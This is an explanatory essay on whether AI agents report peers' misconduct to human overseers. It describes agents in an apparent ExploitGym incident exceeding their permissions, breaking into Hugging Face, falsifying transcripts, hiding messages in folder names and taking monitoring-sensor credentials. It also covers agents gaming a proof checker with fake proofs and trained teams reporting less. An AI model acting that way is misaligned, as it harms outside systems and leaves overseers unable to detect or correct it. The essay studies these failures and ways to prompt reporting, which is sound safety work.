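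The most dangerous default is to treat silence as approval. With a 30-minute limit and 11.5 requests an hour, 78% of requests would go ahead without a human answer. The rule would also fail in a real emergency, which tends to produce many requests at once.

The agent can pass the request to a second human. Two engineers who share one queue of 11.5 requests an hour answer each in about 6.5 minutes on average, compared with two hours for one engineer alone. This is by far the largest improvement here, but it requires a second person who is idle about half the time. The second engineer may also know less about the work or lack the access needed to fix the problem. If both receive the same message, each may assume that the other is handling it, so the system has to show who has taken it on.

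Auto mode combines some of these responses. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the human. If the agent is running without a screen for a human to answer on, the software ends the run. Anthropic avoids treating silence as approval this way, but the run may end halfway through a change, with no agent left to clean up.

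The alternative an agent chooses for itself isn't always safe either. Anthropic describes an incident inside the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the software asked the user what to do. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit.

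For the password, the shop could combine these responses in a fixed order. The sub-agent stops its own tests at once, and software blocks the login tests and the settings file for all 24 agents. The request goes to the front of the engineer's queue, while the other agents carry on with work that doesn't involve customer accounts. If the engineer hasn't accepted the request within 15 minutes, the software calls a second person who is allowed to change the password. The blocks stay in place until one of them answers.

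## Do agents tell humans when other agents misbehave?

So far, the sub-agent in the shop has only had its own discovery to report. Suppose another sub-agent now uses the password to look up customer records, because that is the quickest way to fix its test, and suggests that the first sub-agent do the same. The engineer doesn't know about this. If the first sub-agent tells the engineer, that is peer reporting, in which an agent tells an overseer about another agent's error or misconduct.

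To protect the customers, the sub-agent has to notice that the other agent has exceeded its authority, refuse to do the same, and report it. It might notice but join in anyway. It might also refuse but say nothing, in which case it has behaved well itself but the other agent can keep reading customer records.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI later counted 198 out of 898 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July one of them began leaving messages for the others in a software package store that they all used. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Of the tasks that agents discussed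 with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents got in through exposed login details and software flaws, and some also learnt to falsify parts of their transcripts.

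Most of them wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. They expected it to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI ran no such check.

Several agents acted as orchestrators, though nobody had appointed them. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to that agent. Other coordinators, including two that called themselves JAN183411 and LILY, divided up the attack on Hugging Face. Agents also posted words such as HOLD and VETO to try to stop one another from acting, but others didn't always obey.

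The agents reported to one another constantly. Between 7 and 13 July, they posted about 37,000 messages sharing information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and 6,700 results. They sent urgent alerts and apologised when one turned out to be false. One agent that was running low on budget left a successor a full set of notes. The agents could clearly write useful reports and get them to the right reader, but they wrote them for other agents.

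### Did any agent try to warn a human?

Wijk and colleagues had a model search all the transcripts for agents that warned a human about hacking, cheating or other misconduct by agents, or thought about doing so. It found that between three and six agents briefly considered it, in less than 0.5% of the transcripts, and that none of them tried.

The few agents that considered reporting gave reasons for not doing so. One wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided, in the investigators' paraphrase, "That's not my task". Another recognised a real security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." A third concluded that it had no way to report outside the system. None of them looked for a way to do so. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead. One saw a private key in a log and called for urgent containment there, but the attackers were using the same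 board.

Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, so ignorance doesn't explain why they didn't report it. One acknowledged this and continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". The investigators quote another agent that refused to take part because it had decided that a different agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious, but its refusal removed only one of hundreds of agents from the attack.

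Other agents went further before stopping. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. Another had found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It first asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. So one agent's objection could stop another, at least for a small step.

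Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. At most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with something else rather than refusing to take part.

A single warning might have been enough. Suppose each of the 700 agents in the attack had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human. The chance of at least one alert would then have been

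1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ = 0.999

or 99.9%. Even with a chance of 0.1% each, it would have been about 50%. But the agents were not independent. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. If that model never thinks of telling a human, 700 copies are no better than one. The result also says little about how other models would behave.

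The investigators got the count of three to six by having GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, although copies of Sol made up the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They didn't notice it lying to them, but can't rule that out. An early search for deception also missed the falsified tool calls, which a later search found in at least 96 transcripts.

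So a few more agents may have thought about warning a human. It is less likely that any of them reached one, because OpenAI did not mention a warning when it described how it learnt of the attack.

Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents in their investigation, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The pages were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could by hand and had to trust the agents for much of the rest.

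### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI didn't depend on agents to report one another. It had monitoring software and people on call, and they picked up signs of trouble weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes the following signals:

| Date in 2026 | What reached OpenAI | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
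| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the board. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package store | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They took the store offline, closed the route and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
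| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began to stop the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found | The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

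The first three rows refer to an earlier board. OpenAI wiped that board when it rebuilt the package store, and agents set up the new one within two days of the restart.

By 27 June, a channel for alerting humans had worked. The software had detected something odd and sent an alert, and a person had read it and correctly worked out what the agents were doing. That person or a colleague then judged that the test could go on, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

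Some of the information was lost between humans. The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the board or the importance of the messages between agents. They treated the incident as a break-in and repaired the software that the agents had exploited, but the tests restarted with many of the same impossible tasks. The new board was also harder to recognise, because agents now wrote their messages as folder names.

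The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. It slowed on the 12th, when many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on the 13th. At that point, OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible.

When Hugging Face published its announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does. Each company held part of the evidence, and neither yet had a reason to compare it with the other's.

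The monitoring tool raised the alert on 19 July because agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems were using internal accounts. The alert did not directly concern Hugging Face, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learnt that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI made the link nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

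If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, it could have taken longer. But Hugging Face already had the name of the OpenAI server, so it might have raised the matter itself.

Even then, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test, and the agents read 956 stored secrets in that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with alerts about itself, so a software-based reporting channel needs protection from the agents it monitors.

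OpenAI has since introduced software that monitors agents' reasoning and actions, and says it would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this claim about its own system after the breach, when it knew what to look for. A page also wouldn't have helped if the person on call had made the same decision as on 27 June. OpenAI has changed that rule too, so staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

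### Complaints that nobody read

Agents in another large group did complain. On 3 September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had given 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 472* that the conjectures ranged from simple exercises to unsolved problems.

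The researchers were studying how a swarm collaborates, not testing for cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Each agent had a mathematical persona and an isolated workspace. It could post on a public board, send direct messages and read a shared library. When a proof passed the checker, the system added it to the library.

All the agents had instructions not to cheat. Clark quotes the warning that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it "zero credit". Some began cheating once the swarm reached the harder open conjectures. One agent got a fake proof through a hole in the checker, and the library made the method available to all the others. tbreak, a technology site, reports that fake solutions covered all the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. In all, 14% of the agents cheated.

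Some other agents examined the fake proofs, wrote to their peers about them, boycotted the task and filed complaints, without a human telling them that anything was wrong. They did so even though their instructions promised that the system would catch cheats, which might have led them to assume that the researchers already knew.

But nobody was monitoring the complaint box, skybrian notes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a forum post that quotes the paper. The other agents carried on. The complaints failed at the last step because no human read them, not because agents stayed silent or an orchestrator left something out.

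The cheating spread so fast that a complaint could have been read too late even if someone had been checking for them. Suppose someone opens the complaint box once an hour, and an agent complains as soon as the first fake appears. The complaint waits 30 minutes on average, and there is a 55% chance that it waits longer than 27 minutes, by which time the fakes have covered every open problem. To stop the spread, a complaint would have to trigger something automatic, such as a hold on new library entries until somebody has checked them.

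The swarm had a complaint box and the ExploitGym agents had none, which may explain why the two groups differed in reporting. But they also differed in their models, training and tasks, so the comparison can't show that having the box led agents to report. The honest agents in the swarm may also have had their own reason to report, because each fake took an open problem away from those trying to solve it. An attack on Hugging Face took nothing away from the other agents in the test.

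### Refusing without reporting in Avalon-M1

Both of these cases happened by accident, but Zarov and colleagues deliberately tested the gap between refusing to take part in misbehavior and reporting it. They used the Avalon-M1 teams, which they trained on a shared reward, and put the agents through three simulated scenarios as training went on. One involved taking control from humans, another involved a cyberattack, and in the third, about whistleblowing, engineer agents were asked to sign a doctored safety report.

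The agents' refusal rates hardly changed during training. No agent took control or joined the cyberattack at any stage, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every stage tested. A company that measured only refusals would conclude that training had done no harm.

During training, reporting to humans fell and stayed down in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the whistleblowing scenario, it dipped partway through and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues call the pattern "insularity" because the organisation keeps behaving well but tells outsiders less about what goes wrong.

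Reporting matters because a refusal stops only the agent that refuses. If someone asks nine agents to help with a cyberattack and all nine decline without telling anyone, the attacker can still try a tenth agent, another company's model or a different method. The overseer can't warn the target because they don't know that anyone asked.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but they say their experiments don't isolate the cause. The agents may also have got used to settling everything within the team, since they spent their training talking to each other. Or training on long tasks may weaken habits that the model had at the start, whether or not other agents are involved. One way to separate these explanations would be to train the same model alone on the same tasks. If its reporting fell by as much, working in a team would not be the cause.

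The reward explanation alone doesn't account for the whistleblowing result. Training didn't reward reports in any of the three scenarios, yet reporting recovered in one of them. Perhaps an agent sees a false document it has to sign as its own concern and an attack by others as someone else's, but three scenarios are too few to tell.

### Why would an agent say nothing?

The ExploitGym agents had no tool for reporting misconduct, and some of them said so, which partly explains why they didn't warn a human. But they had internet access, and at least one had found a way to send email. They spent days getting around barriers to a passing score but apparently never looked for a human to warn. The lack of a channel can't explain the Avalon-M1 results, because agents there did report to humans, and did so more often early in training.

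Training may have made silence more likely in both cases. When OpenAI reviewed the training of its internal model, it found that cheating had sometimes been rewarded. One agent, which had to recreate a program it wasn't supposed to see, found a way to copy the hidden original into its answer and was rewarded. OpenAI also found that agents had learnt to pass messages through improvised channels, probably because their teamwork training rewarded collaboration. Warning a human would have used part of an agent's budget without earning any reward. This is an explanation after the fact, though, and nobody has tested it by retraining the model with a reward for warnings.

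Some agents acted as recruiters and persuaded others to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks. When one volunteer tried to put off such an experiment by two hours, another agent replied "please honor commit", and the volunteer appears to have gone ahead. These agents pressured others to take part, but Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which agents told one another to keep quiet in front of humans.

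Pressure also doesn't seem to be the main reason agents joined. The investigators had a model list the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

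The other agents may have mattered more as an authority to consult. An agent with doubts could ask the board, get an answer within minutes and carry on. Both the agent that wanted to send the email and the one that called for containment did this. When agents on the board answer such questions, they take the place of the overseer, even if none of them is trying to hide anything. In Avalon-M1, too, agents reasoned more about their colleagues and offered them more help as training went on. Reporting to humans fell over the same training in two scenarios, but that doesn't show that one change caused the other.

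The quotes, especially "That's not my task", best fit the explanation that agents view their task narrowly. This also fits their ordinary work, where Claude Code's most common reasons for stopping were all to get on with the job and none was to warn the user. An agent that considers only whether something helps it finish will see another agent's break-in as useful or irrelevant. If this explanation is right, adding a reporting tool won't be enough, because the agent also needs to see reporting as part of its job. But the evidence is a handful of remarks that a model picked out of a very large amount of text.

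Deliberate concealment seems less likely. The ExploitGym agents often planned how to get past automatic security checks and a scorer they imagined, but the searches turned up only rare, weak signs that they wanted to hide anything from people. Wijk and colleagues warn that the searches may have missed a few clearer cases. On the evidence so far, most of the agents don't seem to have thought much about humans.

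### What can a simulated scenario show?

Researchers can repeat a simulation with one thing changed, which they can't do with a real event like the Hugging Face incident. Zarov and colleagues put the same situations to the same model at different points in its training and found that reporting fell while refusal stayed the same. No single incident could have shown this, because it involves a model at only one point in its training.

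Simulations are a much weaker guide to how often agents will report, or even refuse, in real work. Almost all agents refused in the Avalon-M1 scenarios, while over 90% of a large group of agents joined a real attack. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and situations were different and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. A scenario about a cyberattack usually presents the attack as a single clear choice, but the ExploitGym agents reached theirs gradually. They had an impossible task, then a message board full of helpful strangers, then some credentials that another agent had found, and each step was only slightly worse than the one before.

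Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better, or treat the harm as unreal. The Hugging Face evidence has this problem too, because the agents knew they were taking a cybersecurity test. At least one wrote that the breach was real, but others may not have considered whether it was.

A simulation needs many runs to rule out rare reports. Suppose researchers run a scenario 30 times and no agent reports in any of the runs. The true rate could still be nearly 10%, since a rate of 10% would produce no reports in 30 runs about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Ruling out a rate as low as 1% would take about 300 runs without a report. Even at a rate of 1%, at least one agent in a group of 700 independent agents would almost certainly report. So a small experiment can show that reporting has fallen a long way, but it can't show that a large group would stay silent.

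Scenarios also tend to supply what is missing in practice, such as clear evidence of wrongdoing and someone to report it to. Real agents may have to find the evidence among thousands of messages and work out who is responsible for them. A simulated report also counts as a success as soon as the agent sends it, whereas the complaints in the DeepMind swarm went to a box that nobody opened.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing, so more real cases may become available for comparison. If investigators followed Wijk and colleagues in searching the transcripts for agents that considered warning someone, they could find out whether the silence at OpenAI was specific to one model.

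The shop could test this before an incident happens. The head of technology could set up a copy of the system with invented customers, and have one sub-agent post a message saying that it has used the live password and that others should try it. The other 23 sub-agents' transcripts would show how many read the message and recognised the problem, how many tried the password, and how many told the engineer. Running the test both with and without a tool for alerting the engineer would show whether the lack of a channel prevented them from reporting. If the engineer didn't know about the test, it would also show how long an alert goes unread.

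## Can agents be given reasons to report?

Suppose the head of technology runs that test and finds that most of the sub-agents recognise the misuse of the password but don't tell the engineer. The shop could train its agents to report, but the training also has to reward them for finishing repairs, and the two aims can conflict.

Suppose the whole team earns a point whenever any agent finishes a repair, and nobody checks how. A sub-agent that uses the customer password finishes its repair, and the team gets the point. If another sub-agent reports it, the engineer stops the repair and the whole team, including the sub-agent that reported, loses the point. Training on this reward would gradually make reports rarer, even though no agent agreed to hide anything. The Avalon-M1 agents also had a shared reward, and their reports to humans fell in two scenarios.

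Removing the team reward wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks in ExploitGym, and none of them warned a human either. The shop would have to penalize agents for staying silent or reward them for reporting.

### Tasks, witnesses and fines

An auditor can check agents at random and fine those that kept quiet about unsafe work. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, ask whether such fines can teach a team to report after it has learned to stay silent.

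In Casheekar and Tangirala's game, each task has several witnesses, agents that can each stop it by reporting. If they all stay silent, the task goes ahead and the team earns its benefit, whether or not the task was safe. If the auditor finds that an agent stayed silent about an unsafe task, the agent is fined, even if another witness reported the task. The fine is deducted from the team's training reward. An agent that faces a 5% chance of an audit and a fine of 10 points expects to lose half a point by staying silent. The researchers call the total expected loss from an agent's silence its deterrence.

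Suppose all the agents share one policy and each stays silent with probability p, independently of the others. If a task has k witnesses, it goes ahead with probability pᵏ. With a total benefit of B and a total deterrence of D, the team's expected reward is

Bpᵏ − Dp

Take B = 1, D = 1.5 and k = 4.

| Chance of silence (p) | Benefit from tasks | Expected fines | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
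| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 1.08 | −0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.35 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

The team does best if its agents always report. But this kind of training doesn't compare every row of the table. It makes small changes in whichever direction raises the reward. A team that starts at 0.5 moves up the table towards reporting, while one that starts at 0.9 moves down it towards silence. The two directions meet where the slope of the reward is zero:

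4p³ − 1.5 = 0, so p = (1.5/4)^(1/3) ≈ 0.72

A team that starts above 0.72 therefore learns to stay silent, even though it would earn more by reporting.

To see why, suppose every agent is silent and each begins to report 1% of the time. Expected fines fall by 1%, which saves the team 0.015. But each task has four witnesses, any of whom can stop it, so about 3.9% of tasks stop and the team loses 0.039 in benefit, more than it saves. If all the agents switched to reporting at once, the team would lose the benefit of 1 but save 1.5 in fines, a net gain of 0.5.

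Any deterrence above 1 makes reporting the best policy in this example, but agents are still pulled towards silence until deterrence reaches k × B, which is 4 here. Extra witnesses create more chances to stop an unsafe task once agents report, but they also make it harder for agents to unlearn silence.

### How to remove the trap

The trap arises because the witnesses share a policy, so training changes them all together, and because each witness still makes its own random choice. Changing either condition can remove the trap.

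Suppose the four witnesses of one task each have their own policy. The auditor puts a deterrence of 1.2 on one of them and 0.1 on each of the others, which again adds up to 1.5. If the first agent raises its reporting rate by one percentage point, the team loses at most 0.01 in benefit and saves 0.012 in fines, so training moves that agent towards reporting, regardless of what the others do. Once it always reports, the task never goes ahead. The other three then have nothing to gain from silence, so a deterrence of 0.1 is enough to move them too. If the auditor spread the 1.5 evenly, each agent would face only 0.375, and a team that almost never reported at first would stay that way.

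The agents can also keep a single policy but act on one random draw, so that they all report or all stay silent. A task then goes ahead with probability p instead of p⁴, and the expected reward becomes (B − D)p, or −0.5p. Reporting 1% more often now gives up 0.01 in expected reward but avoids an expected loss of 0.015, and each further increase in reporting also raises the expected reward. The drawback is that all the agents make the same mistake if the shared decision is wrong.

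Charging the fine only when the unsafe task goes ahead might also help. This removes the trap in Casheekar and Tangirala's example with two witnesses, but they haven't shown that it works with several tasks or when silence has other downsides.

### Did the agents learn to report?

Casheekar and Tangirala tested these ideas with small neural networks, which are far simpler than language models. They built 24 patterns of tasks and witnesses, each with 64 agents, 128 tasks and four or eight witnesses per task, and trained each arrangement twice on every pattern. The agents had already learned to stay silent, and each reported only about once in 80,000 decisions. In half of the situations, the task was legitimate and the agents had to let it continue. A run counted as a recovery if fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones went ahead.

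| Arrangement, with the same audit budget | Unsafe tasks completed | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy, independent choices | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| Several policies, agents assigned at random | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| Several policies, witnesses of the same task separated | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
| One shared policy, one draw for all | under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating the witnesses cut unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points compared with assigning agents to policies at random. But 39 of the 48 runs failed to recover, and eight of the nine that did recover had the same ring-shaped pattern of witnesses.

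One likely reason is that the agents rarely reported, so they had little to learn from during training. In a typical batch of 512 episodes, there was an 82% chance that no agent would report an unsafe task. When Casheekar and Tangirala trained a subset of the runs with separated witnesses four times as long, recoveries rose from 8 to 14 of 24. A company might do better to show its agents examples of good reports before fining them.

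The benefit of separation also shrank when the comparison was fairer. The auditor had originally placed the audits to suit the separated groups. When the randomly assigned groups got audits designed for them, the difference fell to 26 points. When both kinds of groups also had twice the budget, it fell to about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Which agents the auditor checks seems to matter a great deal. On 24 further patterns, 57% of unsafe tasks still went ahead when audits concentrated on the agents best placed to start reporting, compared with 99.98% when the same budget was spread evenly. A company that audits all its agents equally might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that fines don't work.

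The result for the common draw is the most striking, but Casheekar and Tangirala added that experiment later. The common draw also changed exploration during training and the size of the updates, so they can't say how much of the success came from removing the trap.

### What the game leaves out

The agents in the game can't send one another messages. Real agents might use messages to talk one another out of reporting, or to agree to report together, which could work somewhat like a common draw. On the ExploitGym message board, agents stopped one another from taking some steps. But blocking messages wouldn't remove the trap in the game, because it arises without any communication.

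The auditor in the game knows which situations are unsafe and can verify that an agent stayed silent. But in the shop, somebody would have to work out from a trace whether a sub-agent had seen and understood the misuse. The auditor must also know which agents witness which tasks. When Casheekar and Tangirala gave it the wrong witnesses for a tenth of the tasks, unsafe completions with separated witnesses rose from 51% to 66%.

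A report in the game stops everything the reporter witnesses, and the tasks in a situation are either all safe or all unsafe. But a sub-agent in the shop would have to report one bad repair and leave the others alone. The networks also learned which of eight recurring situations called for a report, so the experiments don't show whether agents would recognise misconduct they had never seen.

### Is it easier to report oneself?

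Casheekar and Tangirala contrast their game with two ways of training language models to disclose their own misbehaviour. Confession training gives the model a separate reward for an honest confession and leaves the reward for its main answer unchanged. Self-incrimination training teaches an agent to report itself through a special tool whenever it pursues a secret side task, but the report doesn't block what it is doing.

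Neither kind of self-report stops the work during training, so an agent can admit what it did without losing the reward for the work. A sub-agent that used the password could admit this and still get full credit for the repair. If it reported a teammate, the repair would stop and the team would lose the credit. An agent also has better evidence about itself, because it can see its own instructions and actions but may have to infer a teammate's conduct from a few messages.

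Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested a related method for self-reporting in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a factual question, correctly or incorrectly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. They then gave it longer jobs with a second goal that it was ordered to keep secret. In one job, the model had to book only American Airlines flights for a group of visitors, although those flights cost far more.

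Li and colleagues gave the trained model jobs with and without a hidden goal and asked whether it had one. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 only if the model admits every hidden goal and never claims one it doesn't have. The trained model scored 0.98, while the original model scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden goal. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the job.

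But the trained model carried out its hidden goals as often as before, and it confessed only when asked. The goals were written in its instructions, and its admissions described what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Li and colleagues tested only admissions about the model itself, so it is unclear whether the same training would make it report a teammate.

Training can also change honest reporting in unpredictable ways. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that often admitted when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained 20 copies of it, each with a different random seed, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Half were more honest than the starting model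 and half were less. A company that tests the reporting habits of one version of a model therefore can't assume that the next version will have the same habits, even if it does the job equally well.

Feng and colleagues reduced this variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour when it failed. This made the small model slightly worse at the puzzles. Giving the model a clear rule also helped. When nothing in the prompt determined whether it should write "Thanks for the question", the rate ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. A rule that names the findings an agent must report may therefore survive further training better than a general habit of candour, although the experiment tested a polite phrase and not reports of misconduct.

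Confessions can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a comparison model with no implanted fault described misaligned goals in specific detail. Asking a model how it would behave in future is even less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour across nine tests. When the models saw the exact test items, the correlation rose to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well. So the shop should check its agents' confessions against the traces and shouldn't rely on their promises to report.

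### Paying agents to report others

A dedicated reporting agent could have a different reward from the team it watches. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes "shadow agents" that observe the others without competing with them and earn a reward only for detecting collusion (harmful secret cooperation). Such an agent would lose nothing if its report stopped a repair. The paper also proposes a bounty pool that would pay ordinary agents if an overseer confirmed their reports.

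Human institutions already use similar incentives. Idowu and colleagues describe how MAN, one of a group of truck makers that fixed prices in Europe, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines people who reported wrongdoing in 15 industries, and its findings suggest that payment, protection and anonymity make whistleblower programmes more effective. But an agent has no wages or career, so a bounty can influence it only as a reward in training, as a score it is instructed to maximise, or as a payment to its owner.

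Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, work out a bounty for robots and other agents that act in the physical world. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins. If n agents collude and one reports the rest, it receives their deposits:

reward = (n − 1) × deposit

Suppose four agents would each earn £60 by colluding. Reporting pays at least as well if the deposit is £20 or more, because the reporter receives the other three agents' deposits. If only two agents collude, the deposit has to be at least £60.

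Liu and colleagues say that the scheme suppressed collusion in simulations and in physical tests. Their mathematical argument is weaker because it assumes that every agent that reports gets the full reward, but under the rules only the first agent to make a valid report gets it. The argument also assumes that agents rationally pursue their own profit, which language models don't reliably do.

### Would paid agents make false accusations?

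An agent that can remove its rivals by accusing them may do so, as Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. They simulated agents that marketed products on social media, competed for users as chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents in each simulation behaved well, and the other half ran on a model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these tasks. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and each report immediately removed the accused.

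The badly behaved agents used reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as the others. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others left fewer fish for them. So a selfish agent may report truthfully when others' misconduct hurts it, but this is little evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

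Ye and Steinhardt then compared several methods of handling reports. The scores below measure how well each method removed bad agents without removing good ones. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused is removed at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
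| The same, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reports count by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Checking reports helped in every setting the researchers tested. Removing reporters whose claims failed the check did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents also make mistakes. The last method was the most dependable, ranking first or second in 11 of 12 settings, including ones where the researchers had told the bad agents to be aggressive or to abuse the reports.

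In that method, each agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. With v confirmed reports, its reputation is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + penalties)

In one version, the first false report adds a penalty of 3 and the second adds 6. A new agent that makes one false report falls from 2/3 to 2/6, or 1/3. Its next report then triggers a check only if other agents report the same target. Getting back to 2/3 takes six confirmed reports after one false report and 18 after two. A false report never removes the reporter, so an honest mistake does limited damage.

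This would be awkward in the shop, where a sub-agent stops after one job and its replacement starts with a clean record. The shop could attach the reputation to the shared model instead, but a false report by one copy would then count against all 24. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test either arrangement.

The check can also be wrong. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes tests in which language models judged from verified records whether a source was reporting honestly. The models were good at catching dishonest sources, but they also judged some honest ones to be dishonest, and irrelevant details such as wording affected their verdicts. They had to answer immediately and might do better if they could reason first.

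False accusations can do harm even if nobody removes the accused agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes experiments in which agents that had done a job correctly were told they had caused a problem. In up to 60% of runs, they then damaged their own work. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that the work was right. An accusation should therefore go to a checker or the engineer before anyone asks the accused agent to fix anything.

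### Would agents report just to earn the reward?

Suppose a confirmed report earns £100 and a rejected one costs £25. If q is the chance that the checker confirms the report, the agent profits when

q × £100 > (1 − q) × £25

or when q is above 20%. An agent that invents an accusation with a 5% chance of success would lose £18.75 on average, so the penalty should discourage it. But the same penalty would discourage an honest agent that is only 10% sure another sub-agent has used the customer password. The engineer would probably want that warning. The shop could let agents send uncertain warnings without a bounty or a penalty and pay only for reports with evidence, but none of these studies tests such a split.

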